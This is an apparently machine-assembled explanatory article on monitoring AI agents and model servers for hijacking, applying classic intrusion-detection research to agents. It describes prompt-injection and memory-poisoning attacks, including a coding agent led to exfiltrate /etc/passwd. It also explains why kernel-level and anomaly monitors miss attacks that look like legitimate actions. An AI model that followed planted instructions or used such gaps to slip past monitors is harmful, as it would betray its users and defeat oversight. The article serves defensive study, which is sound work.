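# Runtime integrity monitoring to detect hijacked AI agents and model servers

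## What can be hijacked and what a monitor can see

Runtime integrity monitoring means watching a program while it runs for signs that someone other than its owner now directs it. It is a form of intrusion detection, which the US standards institute NIST defines in its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs that someone has broken, or is about to break, its security policies.

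The handbook assumes ordinary software, whose behaviour programmers fixed in code beforehand. Two newer kinds of program, AI agents and model servers, fit that description less well. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A model server, or inference server, is the process that loads a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and answers requests with the model's outputs. In both, much of the behaviour comes from the learned model and the text it reads, and an attacker can manipulate either without changing any code.

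### An agent session and a server request

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design of an AI agent, in which a language model does the reasoning, a tool framework acts on the machine, and a control loop carries prompts, tool calls and results between the two. When a user asks an agent on her laptop to summarise a document and save some notes, the loop sends her request to the model, usually over an encrypted connection to a remote server. The model returns a tool call, which is a request to run a named function, in this case one that reads the file. The agent software runs the function, adds the file's text to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The model may next request a web page or a shell command. Eventually it requests a write to the notes file and returns the summary. A session is one such run from start to finish.

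Apart from the reasoning itself, all of this passes through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, processes and network connections. Programs must use system calls to access any of these. On Linux, reading the document appears as a call named `openat2`, reaching the model's server as `connect`, and running a shell command as `execve`, which starts another program. A short request can produce many events. The test sessions recorded in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 3,500 events each.

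Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server responds to a `tools/list` request with the names, descriptions and input formats of its tools. The agent runs a tool by sending `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments.

How much a monitor can see of that MCP server depends on where the server runs. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists two standard ways to carry messages. In one, the agent software starts the server as a child process on the same machine and exchanges lines of text with it, so the local kernel handles every file the tool opens. In the other, messages travel over HTTP. If the tool runs on someone else's computer, the user's kernel has a record of the connection but not of what the tool did there.

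A request to a model server takes a different path. In the open-source server vLLM, as its *Architecture Overview* describes, an API server process receives the prompt over HTTP, splits it into tokens (the word fragments a model works on) and passes them over a socket to an engine process. The engine schedules the work and hands it to worker processes, one for each graphics processor (GPU), which run the model. A typical setup with four GPUs has six processes. The workers load the weights when the server starts, so the file access that determines which model answers may happen weeks before the request. A monitor that follows only the network-facing process will also miss the workers, which hold the model.

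### Code, decisions and artefacts

In a code hijack, the attacker's code runs inside the process or one of its tools. King and colleagues describe a case in which a user runs an agent with a third-party MCP server. During routine work, the server's package silently reads a credentials file, copies the contents to a hidden temporary file and posts them to an address the attacker controls. The model's output contains no instruction to do any of this, and the user still gets the summary she requested. They also cite a directory with more than 20,000 third-party MCP servers as of mid-2026, drawn from public package collections.

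A decision hijack leaves the code unchanged, so every program involved is still the one the owner installed. The attacker plants text that steers the model, most often through prompt injection, in which the model reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. Zheng and colleagues staged such an attack by telling a coding agent to download and build a C project whose README file pointed to a web page containing a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent `/etc/passwd`, the machine's list of user accounts, to a collection server, using a command disguised as a build step. In an example from *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a product review contains a hidden claim that the user has authorised a tip, with an instruction to call the payment tool. In the summary session, a one-sentence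 instruction in the document to mail the file to a stranger could be enough.

Artefact tampering is an unauthorised change to the weights, configuration, libraries or memory files that shape the model's behaviour. For example, the vLLM server takes the model as an argument to its start command. Someone who can edit that argument, or replace the model file it points to, can make the server use different weights without changing its address or code. Zhang and colleagues list three routes to live model poisoning: a compromised channel for model updates, a tampered runtime environment, and a compromised model repository.

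A real attack can fall into more than one of these categories. A tampered MCP package may hide an instruction in a tool description and contain no malicious code. The model reads the instruction when the agent lists its tools, so the altered artefact causes a decision hijack. Memory files can be used in the same way. Some agents keep notes in a file such as `MEMORY.md` and reread it in each new session, and King and colleagues include attacks that poison this file. The attacker writes to the file once, and the harm may come in a later session where the agent reads its own notes and no break-in occurs.

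### Where a monitor can sit

The lowest level to monitor is the kernel. On Linux, this is usually done with eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel to report chosen events. Kernel monitoring is hard to bypass because a program needs the kernel to open a file or a connection. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for products that check agents' actions as they happen, rates its bypass risk the lowest of any design it considers, because an attacker would have to break the kernel itself or run outside the monitored environment. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a system that traces which processes touch which files, explicitly assumes that the kernel and hardware start out trustworthy, that the attacker has not gained kernel privileges, and that the agent software is untrusted.

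A monitor in that position records an agent's actions without their meaning. Kernel evidence (the record of system calls, processes, files and connections) consists of entries like `connect`, `write` and `open`. The AARM specification points out that it doesn't include "send email" or "query database", the user's request, the model's reasoning or the earlier course of the session. The monitor can also miss some of the agent's processes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes attacks on several agents under eBPF observation, in which the monitor at first attached to only one process. It detected the sub-agents and the tools running in containers only after it was extended to every child process and to all commands for Docker, the software that runs programs in isolated containers.

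A monitor can also collect evidence from a second place, the agent software itself. This application evidence consists of the prompts, tool descriptions, tool calls and replies that the software records, so it supplies the meaning that kernel evidence lacks. However, it covers only what happens inside the agent's own program. Zheng and colleagues note that a single shell command can escape this record, because the log shows that the agent ran a script but not what the script then started. In the credentials theft above, the transcript contains an ordinary tool call and an ordinary reply. The log may also be untrustworthy, since the software that keeps it may itself be under attack.

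The July 2026 version of MCP makes application evidence easier to collect for single calls but harder to collect for whole sessions. As described in Model Context Protocol (2026), it puts the method and tool name in the headers of each HTTP request, where a gateway (a checkpoint between agent and tools) can read them without opening the message. It also removes the protocol's session identifier, so an operator who wants to judge a whole session has to link its calls by some other means.

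The third place is inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these and look for patterns that occur when the model follows a planted instruction. Of the three places, only this one lets a monitor observe the step where the model turns text into a decision. Recording activations requires access to the machine that runs the model, which a company renting a model over the internet normally lacks. Zheng and colleagues also object that research on models' inner reasoning covers only the model and does not connect that reasoning to its effects on the system. If a tool steals credentials without any instruction from the model, the activations contain no sign of the theft.

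For the three examples, the records would look roughly like this:

| Compromise | Kernel | Agent or server software | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code hijack: a tool package steals credentials | A read of the credentials file, then an outgoing connection | An ordinary tool call and reply | Nothing; the model took no part |
| Decision hijack: a planted sentence makes the agent send a file | A file read and a connection, much as in a legitimate upload | The planted text and the tool call that followed it | Possibly a trace of the model acting on the planted text |
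| Artefact tampering: the server loads other weights | A different file path at start-up, or an earlier write to the usual file | Normal requests, with replies that may or may not look different | Values unlike those of a trusted copy, if someone has kept one to compare |

### What the word integrity covers

People often conflate three questions when they ask whether an agent is "behaving properly". The first is whether the right code is running, with the right weights and settings. An operator can check this by comparing files against known fingerprints, or by attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software or model a machine loaded. Integrity in the strict sense covers only this first question. The second is whether the behaviour is usual, which requires a baseline, a description of normal behaviour to compare against. The third is whether the behaviour serves the user, which requires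 knowing what the user wanted.

The agent that mailed out the account list was running the right code. Its actions may even have been usual, since coding agents fetch pages and run commands all day, but they did not serve the person who had asked for a build. Unusual actions can also be exactly what the user asked for, as when an agent compiles a program for the first time. The AARM specification therefore forbids vendors to claim compliance on kernel monitoring alone. It says kernel monitoring is good at enforcing flat prohibitions, but some decisions to allow, deny or defer an action depend on context that system calls do not carry.

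Even if a monitor could be certain that an action did not serve the user, that would not prove a hijack. *Agent-Warden* lists three possible causes of harmful system calls by an agent: prompt injection, model hallucination, and unintended behaviour of the agent framework. Only the first involves an attacker. An agent can produce identical system calls whether it deletes a folder because a planted email told it to or because it misjudged its task. The older literature describes a similar problem with human users. NIST lists authorised users who misuse their privileges as one cause of incidents, and also gives the harmless example of someone who mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong computer.

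Telling a hijack from an overreach takes evidence of where the instruction came from, and most of that evidence is in the application record. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. After a hijack, someone has to find the planted text or bad package before it reaches the next session. An overreach has no such source to remove, so the owner has to narrow the agent's permissions or switch to a different model. But the emergency response can be the same for both. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes (a system that runs containers across many machines), calls for a single rehearsed action that revokes the agent's credentials, shuts it down and cuts its network access, regardless of the cause.

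King and colleagues also study a case that fits neither description, in which the user asks for something harmful under an innocent pretext. The agent is serving its user but harming whoever owns the machine or the data. A monitor that checks actions only against the user's request would not flag the session.

### Methods of detection and how to score them

Signature-based detection compares events with patterns of known attacks. In NIST's example, a signature matches an email with the attachment "freepics.exe", but an attacker can evade it by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". The method works well on known threats and poorly on new or disguised ones. It also misses attacks made up of several events when no single event is a clear sign of attack. This makes it less useful for monitoring agents, because reading a file and opening a connection are each harmless on their own.

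Anomaly-based detection compares events with a baseline learned from observation, typically over days or weeks, so it can catch new attacks. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends it for the log of an agent's requests to the Kubernetes control system, with alerts for kinds of request the agent has never made, parts of the system it has never touched, and abnormal request rates. NIST warns that a fixed baseline goes stale as the system changes, while an attacker can distort one that keeps updating by increasing malicious activity slowly enough. It adds that attacks already under way during training become part of the baseline, and that legitimate work done once a month sets off an alarm. Agents make such false alarms more of a problem because they choose their programs to suit the task. Zheng and colleagues observe that a filter built around `git` commands fails as soon as the agent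 gets the same result with `curl` and `bash`.

In specification-based detection, a person writes down what a program may do, and the monitor reports every departure. Ko (1995), in *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, proposed it for programs that run with special rights on Unix systems. Detectors of the time could spot an exploit only if the vulnerability was already known. Ko avoided this by deriving each specification from the program's function and the system's security policy, and his prototype caught several known attacks immediately. This approach is harder to apply to agents because plain-language instructions define much of their function at run time, too late for anyone to write it into a specification. Narrow rules are still possible. For example, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* includes a rule to kill any process that tries to open a credentials file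 inside a sandbox that should not contain one.

All these methods produce both false positives, which are alerts on harmless activity, and false negatives, which are attacks that raise no alert. Tuning a detector to reduce one generally increases the other. The false-positive rate is the share of normal sessions that a detector flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real attacks, which is closer to what an analyst working through alerts experiences. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. At the same false-positive rate, a detector that has high precision when half the sessions are hijacked may have almost none when one in 100,000 is.

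Many studies instead report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen normal case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it does not depend on where an operator sets the alarm threshold, and the operator cannot use it alone to predict how many false alarms will occur each day. AUROC does depend on what the researchers count as an attack. King and colleagues score whole sessions and count a session as malicious only if the planted attack visibly took effect, so a session in which the agent loaded a poisoned file but never acted on it does not count as an attack.

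## Baselines for conventional programs

### Short sequences of system calls

Early anomaly detectors mostly profiled users and raised an alert when someone behaved unusually. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) profiled programs instead. They modeled their approach on the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own molecules from foreign ones. They defined a program's "self" as the order in which it normally makes system calls. They studied programs that run as root, the Unix administrator account with access to everything, because breaking into these programs does the most damage and because they do a narrow job in much the same way every day.

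The monitor first records the system calls a program makes in normal use, slides a short window along the record and stores every pattern it finds. It then slides the same window along a new run and counts the patterns missing from the store. The 1996 version of the method stored pairs of calls and the distance between them, for example `read` one place after `open`. The version in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) stored whole sequences, which are easier to follow by hand.

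An imaginary program reads its settings, reads a document and writes it out, then adds a line to a log. A normal run makes ten calls. A window of three calls yields eight sequences: open-read-close, read-close-open, close-open-read, open-read-write, read-write-close, write-close-open, close-open-write and open-write-close. The table compares later runs with these sequences.

| Run | System calls | Sequences missing from the store |
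|---|---|---|
| The same job again | open, read, close, open, read, write, close, open, write, close | 0 of 8 |
| A longer settings file that takes two reads | open, read, read, close, open, read, write, close, open, write, close | 2 of 9 |
| Injected code opens a network connection in place of the first write | open, read, close, open, read, connect, close, open, write, close | 3 of 8 |
| The program reads a secret file in place of the document | open, read, close, open, read, write, close, open, write, close | 0 of 8 |

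The method flags the injected connection, but it also flags the longer settings file, which is harmless, and would keep doing so until someone added that run to the store. It does not detect the theft of the secret file because it ignores the arguments of each call, including file names.

Hofmeyr and colleagues also measured the distance from each new sequence to the closest stored one by counting the positions where the two differed. A run's score was the largest of these distances, so small differences did not add up to a high score over a long run. This measure doesn't distinguish the longer settings file from the injected connection in the example, because each produces a sequence that differs from the closest stored one in one call out of three.

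### What the experiments found

Forrest and colleagues tested mainly `sendmail`, a complicated mail program with several known vulnerabilities, but also the print program `lpr`. They sent 112 artificial messages that varied in features such as length, content and forwarding, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. At a window of six, the store held only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Ordinary runs of other programs, such as `ls` and `ftp`, were easy to tell apart from `sendmail` because roughly 5 to 32% of their patterns were missing from its store.

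Real attacks produced weaker signals. The longest window covered eleven calls. At that length, attacks that planted code in `sendmail` through its logging system produced traces with 1.7 to 5.3% of patterns missing from the normal profile. The figure was 2.2% for an attack on `lpr` and 0.3% for one that abused an old mail alias. A forwarding loop, in which two accounts bounce a message back and forth, scored 2.3%, higher than either of those two attacks. Such a loop can slow a machine down with hundreds of messages, but it isn't an attack. Forrest and colleagues set no alarm threshold and called their results preliminary.

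The 1998 study added the file-transfer server `wu.ftpd` and, more importantly, tested the method on programs in ordinary use. Hofmeyr and colleagues traced 2,766 `lpr` print jobs over two weeks on 77 machines at MIT, and separately traced `lpr` on one machine at the University of New Mexico. Both sites ran the same program on the same operating system, but in one comparison their stores shared only 141 sequences, which was 40% of the New Mexico store and 29% of the MIT one. Both stores still exposed the one known `lpr` attack almost identically.

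After training on 700 jobs, the detector produced about one false positive per 100 jobs, or two a day at MIT, and doubling the training data halved that rate. The researchers traced several of these alarms to causes such as a full disk, a missing device file and a machine with an unusual configuration, some of which an administrator would want to know about. The error rate is hard to generalise because the researchers had only one attack to test against and set the threshold to catch it.

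Both papers list attacks the method would miss. One is logging in with someone else's password, which would go undetected because every program involved behaves normally. A decision hijack is similar, since the agent uses its owner's access and tools on behalf of someone else.

### Checking every jump

System calls give only a coarse view of a program, which may execute millions of instructions between one call and the next. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) introduced the technique of the same name, which works at the level of those instructions. It targets attacks that exploit memory errors such as a buffer overflow, in which input runs past the space reserved for it and overwrites adjacent memory. If that memory holds the address of the next instruction, the attacker can send the program somewhere its programmers never intended.

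The defence starts with a tool that analyses the program's machine code in advance and maps all the jumps the program may legitimately make. Most jumps have a fixed destination and need checking only once. For jumps whose destination the program computes as it runs, the tool rewrites the code to place a number at each permitted destination and check for that number before each jump.

Suppose a sorting function receives one of two comparison functions, "less than" or "greater than", and calls it. The tool marks the start of both comparison functions with the number 17. Just before the call, the sorting function checks for that number at the destination and stops the program if it is missing. An attacker who has overwritten the destination address can still redirect the call from one comparison function to the other, but not to a function that opens a shell.

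Unlike a learned baseline, this check doesn't depend on recorded runs, so a rare but legitimate path raises no alarm. Abadi and colleagues proved the scheme correct for a simplified machine, even against an attacker who can change any data in the program's memory at any time. The proof assumes that the attacker can't change the code or run data as code. On standard benchmark programs, the checks increased running time by 16% on average and 45% in the worst case. Abadi and colleagues also examined well-known exploits by hand and concluded that their scheme would have stopped nearly all of them. The exceptions were attacks like the Nimda worm, in which a server misread a web address and launched a command shell by a route that its own code allowed.

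### Attacks that change only data

That exception turned out to be large. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005), in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, attacked real web, file-transfer and remote-login servers without diverting the programs from their permitted paths. The attacks altered configuration data, the user's identity, input the program had already checked, or the variable holding a security decision. In one SSH server, a variable recorded whether the user had logged in. After an attacker overwrote it, the server rejected the attacker's password but still let the attacker in through the branch written for legitimate users.

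Control-flow integrity does not detect this attack because every jump is one the program's control-flow graph allows. A monitor that checks system calls against stored sequences is likely to miss it too. Chen and colleagues point out that corrupting the data requires no system call, and that the server then behaves as it would after any successful login. They thought monitors that also examine the arguments of calls could catch some of their attacks, such as one that made a web server run a shell, but not the one on the login variable. Twenty years later, Chong (2025) still judged in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* that defenders had not adequately addressed the threat.

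A decision hijack has the same form. When a planted sentence leads an agent to email out a file, the control loop receives a tool call, looks up the tool and runs it, as it does for a request from the user. The processor handles both the model's weights and the conversation as data. A check on jumps can show that the loop called the mail function by a permitted route, but not whether the user or the planted sentence prompted the email.

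The comparison fails in two ways, both of which make agents easier to attack. Chen and colleagues needed a memory error to exploit, detailed knowledge of each server, and a chance to change the critical value after the program set it but before its last use. They gave up on attacking `sendmail` because they didn't know the program well enough. Someone planting text for an agent needs no memory error, since the agent's job is to read documents, and can write the instruction in ordinary English.

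The second difference is that a prompt injection involves no illegitimate write for the conventional remedy to detect. *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* applies the idea of a map to data as well as jumps, listing which instructions may have written each value a program reads. That would expose the overwritten login variable, because the code that wrote to it is not on the variable's list. In a prompt injection, the hostile content arrives in a document that reaches the model by the route its designers built for documents.

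### Writing the rules by hand

Specification-based detection, Ko's approach of writing down what a program may do, can take a call's arguments into account. Sekar, Bowen and Segal (1999), in *On Preventing Intrusions by Process Behavior Monitoring*, turned it into a system that blocks a forbidden call before the kernel carries it out. Their example is `fingerd`, a small server that tells remote users who is logged in. The 1988 Internet worm broke into it through a buffer overflow. `fingerd` needs to start only one other program, `/usr/ucb/finger`, so a one-line rule has the monitor end the process if it tries to start anything else. The rule works whatever code the attacker injects, as long as that code tries to start a different program.

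The same language can describe relations between processes. A privileged program may check that a user has permission to open a file and then open it, leaving a brief gap in which another process can swap the file. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss such attacks because the privileged program makes its usual calls in the usual order. Sekar and colleagues wrote a rule that treats the check and the opening as an indivisible step and reports any process that changes the file in between.

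The main drawback is the labour of writing the rules, which requires someone who understands the program to work from manuals and security advisories. Hofmeyr and colleagues objected that people make mistakes in such rules just as they do in programs, and that the rules may permit behaviour that is legal but never normally happens. On the other hand, behaviour that is intended but rare raises no alarm.

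The evidence on new attacks is mixed. *Experiences with specification based intrusion detection* reports tests on data from a 1999 evaluation by the US defence research agency DARPA. The method caught known and unknown attacks with very few false alarms, and the rules took only modest effort to write. But Sekar, Gupta and colleagues (2002), in *Specification-based Anomaly Detection*, concede that specifications are worse than anomaly detection at catching some new attacks, especially network probing and floods of traffic meant to disable a service. This makes sense, since each packet in a flood may be legal and only the quantity unusual. They therefore combined the two methods.

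An agent with a shell may have good reason to start almost any program, so few rules for an agent can be as tight as the one for `fingerd`. In *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes rules for the steps in a task instead of for system calls. A rule might require a named person to approve a payment before the agent calls the payment tool. The monitor can mark a required step as observed, unobserved, violated or unknown, so that a gap in the logs doesn't count as proof that nobody gave approval. The proposal is conceptual, and Brömme reports no detection results.

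### Following cause and effect

A provenance graph records how events are connected. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its links are events, such as a process reading a file or starting another process. An analyst who finds a suspicious connection can follow the links backwards to see what led to it, or forwards from a malicious file to see what else it affected. A detector can also search the graph for suspicious chains of events.

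The graph captures relations that a window of three or ten calls can't. In the case where a coding agent sent out `/etc/passwd`, the graph would link the agent to the web page it fetched and the command it started, and link that command to the account list and the attacker's server. The path stays connected even if a program takes these steps an hour apart or splits them between several processes.

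A connection in the graph doesn't prove influence, however. If a process reads twenty files and then sends a message, the graph has to include all twenty as possible causes, because the kernel has no record of what happened inside the process. The problem gets worse the longer a process runs and the more it reads. A model server's worker may handle thousands of requests from different users, so almost everything it produces is linked to everything it has received. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale with an agent. The graph shows that the agent read both the user's request and the poisoned document, but not which of them led to the email. Some designers try to recover that information from prompts and tool calls. King and colleagues mention three recent graph-based detectors for agents, AgentSentry, AuthGraph and FlowGuard, all of which collect evidence from the application.

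### Two objections to anomaly detection

Stefan Axelsson made the best-known statistical objection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which concerns the loss of precision when attacks are rare. If *r* is the share of events that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then

precision = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

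Suppose a detector flags one in 100 normal print jobs, roughly the rate in the MIT experiment, and catches every attack. If one job in 10,000 is an attack, precision is about 1%, so an administrator investigates around 100 false alarms for each attack. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to detectors that score an agent's tool calls.

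Adding more detectors can make the false-alarm problem worse. Hofmeyr and colleagues point out that each additional independent detector reduces an attacker's chance of escaping them all, but the false alarms add up. Three such detectors that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 0.8%. But if each also flags 1% of normal jobs, the administrator gets about three times as many false alarms as from one detector. For this reason, they said they would rather tolerate missed attacks than false alarms.

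Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised a different objection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), which asks why operators rarely used machine learning to detect network attacks despite years of promising research. Machine learning, they argue, is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at recognising something new. A spam filter can learn from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually has only normal examples and treats everything else as suspect. That works in a closed world, where the examples cover everything normal, but real network traffic varies too much for any set of examples to do so.

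Sommer and Paxson add that a bad product recommendation does a shop little harm, while every false alarm from an intrusion detector takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. The detector also reports only that something is unusual, so the analyst still has to work out whether it is harmful. They recommend that people who use machine learning for this give the detector a narrow task and understand why it works. Forrest and colleagues did something close to this when they chose a few programs with limited jobs.

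### What a model server and an agent have in common with sendmail

Learned baselines depend on the code staying much the same, the program having a limited range of behaviours, and someone observing it long enough to see most of them. Control-flow integrity and written specifications need less observation, but someone must still know in advance what the program may do. Even when all these conditions hold, an attacker may imitate normal behaviour.

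A model server roughly meets all three. Between updates it runs the same code and repeats the same cycle of receiving a request, running the model and returning the output. A busy server can provide thousands of examples in an hour. It should rarely need to start a shell or contact an unfamiliar address, so a rule almost as strict as the one for `fingerd` may be practical. The main exceptions come at start-up and after updates. Abadi and colleagues warn that programs which generate code as they run, or load unexpected code, make the assumptions behind control-flow integrity harder to satisfy, and many model servers compile code for their GPUs when they start. A server with tampered weights can also go through the same cycle, because the regularity is in how the process runs rather than in the model's answers.

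A general-purpose agent does not meet the second condition. Hofmeyr and colleagues preferred monitoring programs to monitoring users because users do a wide variety of things and change their habits over time. An agent that takes on whatever its user asks has the same problem, since it may compile a program in one session and sort photographs in the next. The first condition holds for the agent software but not for the scripts the agent writes and runs. More observation helps less than it did with `sendmail`, whose store stopped growing after a few thousand calls, because each new task can require programs the agent has never used. An agent limited to a few fixed tools, such as one that only looks up orders and issues refunds, is much closer to the programs these methods were designed for.

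## When hijacked and normal actions look the same to the operating system

A decision hijack makes a general-purpose agent even harder to monitor, since the attacker may want the agent to do something it already does every day. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system built around agents, says a monitor of system calls can't detect prompt injection, just as a firewall that filters network packets can't detect SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in the text of a web form. The paper offers this only as an intuition, but a limited version of the claim has a short proof.

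### The argument

1. In a decision hijack, every program involved is the one the owner installed, so a check on the code finds nothing wrong.
2. The agent acts with permissions it already holds, so the kernel has no reason to refuse.
3. The monitor receives a limited description of each operation, such as which account changed which file and how. For at least one operation the attacker wants, that description is identical to the description of something a user might legitimately ask for.
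4. A rule that depends only on the description gives the same verdict whenever the description is the same.

The rule must therefore either allow both operations or flag both. Moving it deeper into the kernel or replacing it with a trained classifier doesn't help, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the two operations apart. The SSH server with the overwritten login variable posed the same problem.

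The third premise is the one open to dispute. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, state it formally. For a resource *R*, such as a file, let *L*(*R*) be the legitimate operations on it and *A*(*R*) the operations an attacker induces. Let π(*x*) be the exact input a given monitor receives about operation *x*. The difficulty arises when there is some *a* in *A*(*R*) and some *ℓ* in *L*(*R*) for which

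π(*a*) = π(*ℓ*).

The first version of the paper, from July 2026, made the stronger claim that *A*(*R*) is a subset of *L*(*R*). Every attack operation on the file would then also be a legitimate one, and no rule of this kind could catch any attack without flagging some normal use. The revised version requires only that the two sets overlap, so its conclusion applies only to attacks that match a legitimate operation. It explicitly does not claim that all attacks do, or that software in the operating system may never look at a file's contents.

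A detection rule can still be useful when an attack looks the same as a normal action, even though it can't be perfect. Suppose agents change a certain settings file in 2% of normal sessions and 60% of hijacked ones. Flagging every change would catch 60% of hijacks with a false-positive rate of 2%, although each of those changes could have been legitimate. The alarm would be worthless only if the two percentages were equal. Experiments are needed to measure how much they differ in practice.

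### The confused deputy

The second premise, about permissions, describes an old problem in computer security. Norm Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used. To let it save these statistics, the operators gave it permission to write to any file in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

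Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse names in other directories, since users have good reasons to send output elsewhere, and a list of forbidden names would need updating with every new sensitive file. The code was correct until someone granted the licence. He concludes that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from two parties and had no way to tell the operating system which one it was acting for.

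Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and grant the right to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and each user would hand over another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not hand over a token for it.

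An AI agent is the same kind of deputy, because it holds its user's permissions while reading text from people who have none. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the agent is harder to fix than the compiler. Programmers can make a compiler keep the user's file separate from the statistics file, but a language model predicts the next token from a single sequence containing both its instructions and the document it is reading, with no built-in boundary between them. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will fully fix prompt injection.

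Capabilities also help less when the attacker and the user want changes to the same file. An agent that keeps notes must have permission to write them, so it can also write a note that an attacker prompted.

### Agents that rewrite their own memory

Chen and colleagues study this last case. They call an agent's stored memory, instructions (including its persona and rules of conduct) and configuration (including its scheduled tasks) its self-state. A file is part of the self-state if changing it can affect what the agent later decides, does or remembers. In a self-state attack, the attacker gets the agent to change one of these files using the agent's own legitimate permissions.

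The attacker has no direct access to the machine and can only plant text where the agent will read it. The researchers assume this succeeds, because they want to know what the operating system can do afterwards. They also assume the agent can't alter the kernel, the monitor or the backups.

One of their monitors describes each file event by five features: the file's path, the kind of event (write, create, delete, rename or attribute change), the change in size, the permissions before and after, and the time since the last event of the same kind on that file. None of these features depends on what the text means. Suppose a user tells her agent to remember "Ask Dana about new suppliers." and a planted document causes it to remember "Pay new suppliers right away." Both sentences have 29 characters, so if the agent adds either one to the same file after the same interval, all five features are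 the same. A cryptographic fingerprint of the file would change in both cases, but it would show only that the file had changed.

The researchers classified attacks by the part of self-state they target, the kind of change (modifying, adding, deleting or blocking access) and the size of the change. This produced 23 types, which they turned into 43 attacks on particular files. They ran the experiments on the core of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer.

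The agent had four workloads: coding exercises, research questions, operations tasks that involved adjusting its own settings, and general help with files. Chen and colleagues recorded 236 normal sessions and set aside 60 for testing. The agent changed at least one self-state file in 150 of the 236 sessions, so these changes are part of its normal work.

They compared these with 55 attack sessions. In 35, the model itself made the change after reading planted content. In the other 20, the researchers made the change directly through the agent's account, so those sessions show what a monitor would record but not whether the attack would work on a model. Five recording tools ran at once, and the researchers kept a session only if no tool had lost events, so missing records can't explain the results. A busy machine outside the laboratory may well lose some.

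### What the defences could do

The researchers tried six operations on a memory file under five configurations of preventive access controls. Some configurations blocked one way of changing the file but left another open. For example, marking a file read-only may not protect it if the agent can still write to the folder that contains it. The configurations that blocked every tested attack operation also blocked the matching legitimate updates, so they would have blocked the user's note about Dana as well as the attacker's.

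The detectors varied much more. Each gave one verdict per session. For each detector, the table shows the number of normal test sessions it flagged and the 95% confidence interval for the share of attacks it caught.

| Detector | Condition for an alarm | Attacks caught | Normal sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any self-state file differs from a stored snapshot | 87.5–100% | 32 of 60 |
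| Falco | The agent, or a program it started, changes a self-state file | 66.7–88.7% | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | A process makes a sequence of six system calls not seen in training | 100% | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | The session's provenance graph is far from normal ones | 73.2–95.1% | 35 of 47 |
| Size and timing, one baseline for all workloads | A write has an unusual size or time gap | 59.3–100% | 10 of 60 |
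| Size and timing, one baseline per workload | The same, compared with the same kind of work | 70.8–100% | 7 of 60 |
| Logistic regression | A trained classifier's score passes a threshold | 41.7–90% | 7 of 60 |
| CART, a decision tree | The same | 41.9–90% | 3 of 60 |
| FIGS, a set of small trees | The same | 34.8–80% | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged all 32 normal sessions in which the agent changed its own state and none of the 28 in which it didn't. These results were correct, but an owner learns little from a report that a file has changed when the agent is supposed to take notes. Falco flagged 21 of the same 32 sessions (66%), which is close to the lower end of the interval for the rate at which it flagged attacks, so its rule hardly distinguished normal sessions from attacks.

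STIDE uses the stored-sequence method of Forrest and Hofmeyr with a window of six calls. It caught every attack it could score, but it also flagged nearly every normal session, including 26 of the 28 with no change to self-state. The alarm condition was strict because one unfamiliar sequence triggered it, whereas Hofmeyr and colleagues had measured how far each sequence was from the stored ones. Even so, the result suggests that an agent's behaviour doesn't settle into a small set of sequences as `sendmail`'s did. UNICORN could not process all the graphs, and it also flagged most of the normal sessions it did process.

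The last five detectors raised far fewer false alarms, but they could score only 23 of the 55 attacks because the other 32 contained no write whose size they could measure. Even at the top of its interval, CART would catch only about 21 of the 55. If hijacks are rare, say one session in 1,000, its false-positive rate of 3 in 60 would give the operator about 50 false alarms for each attack.

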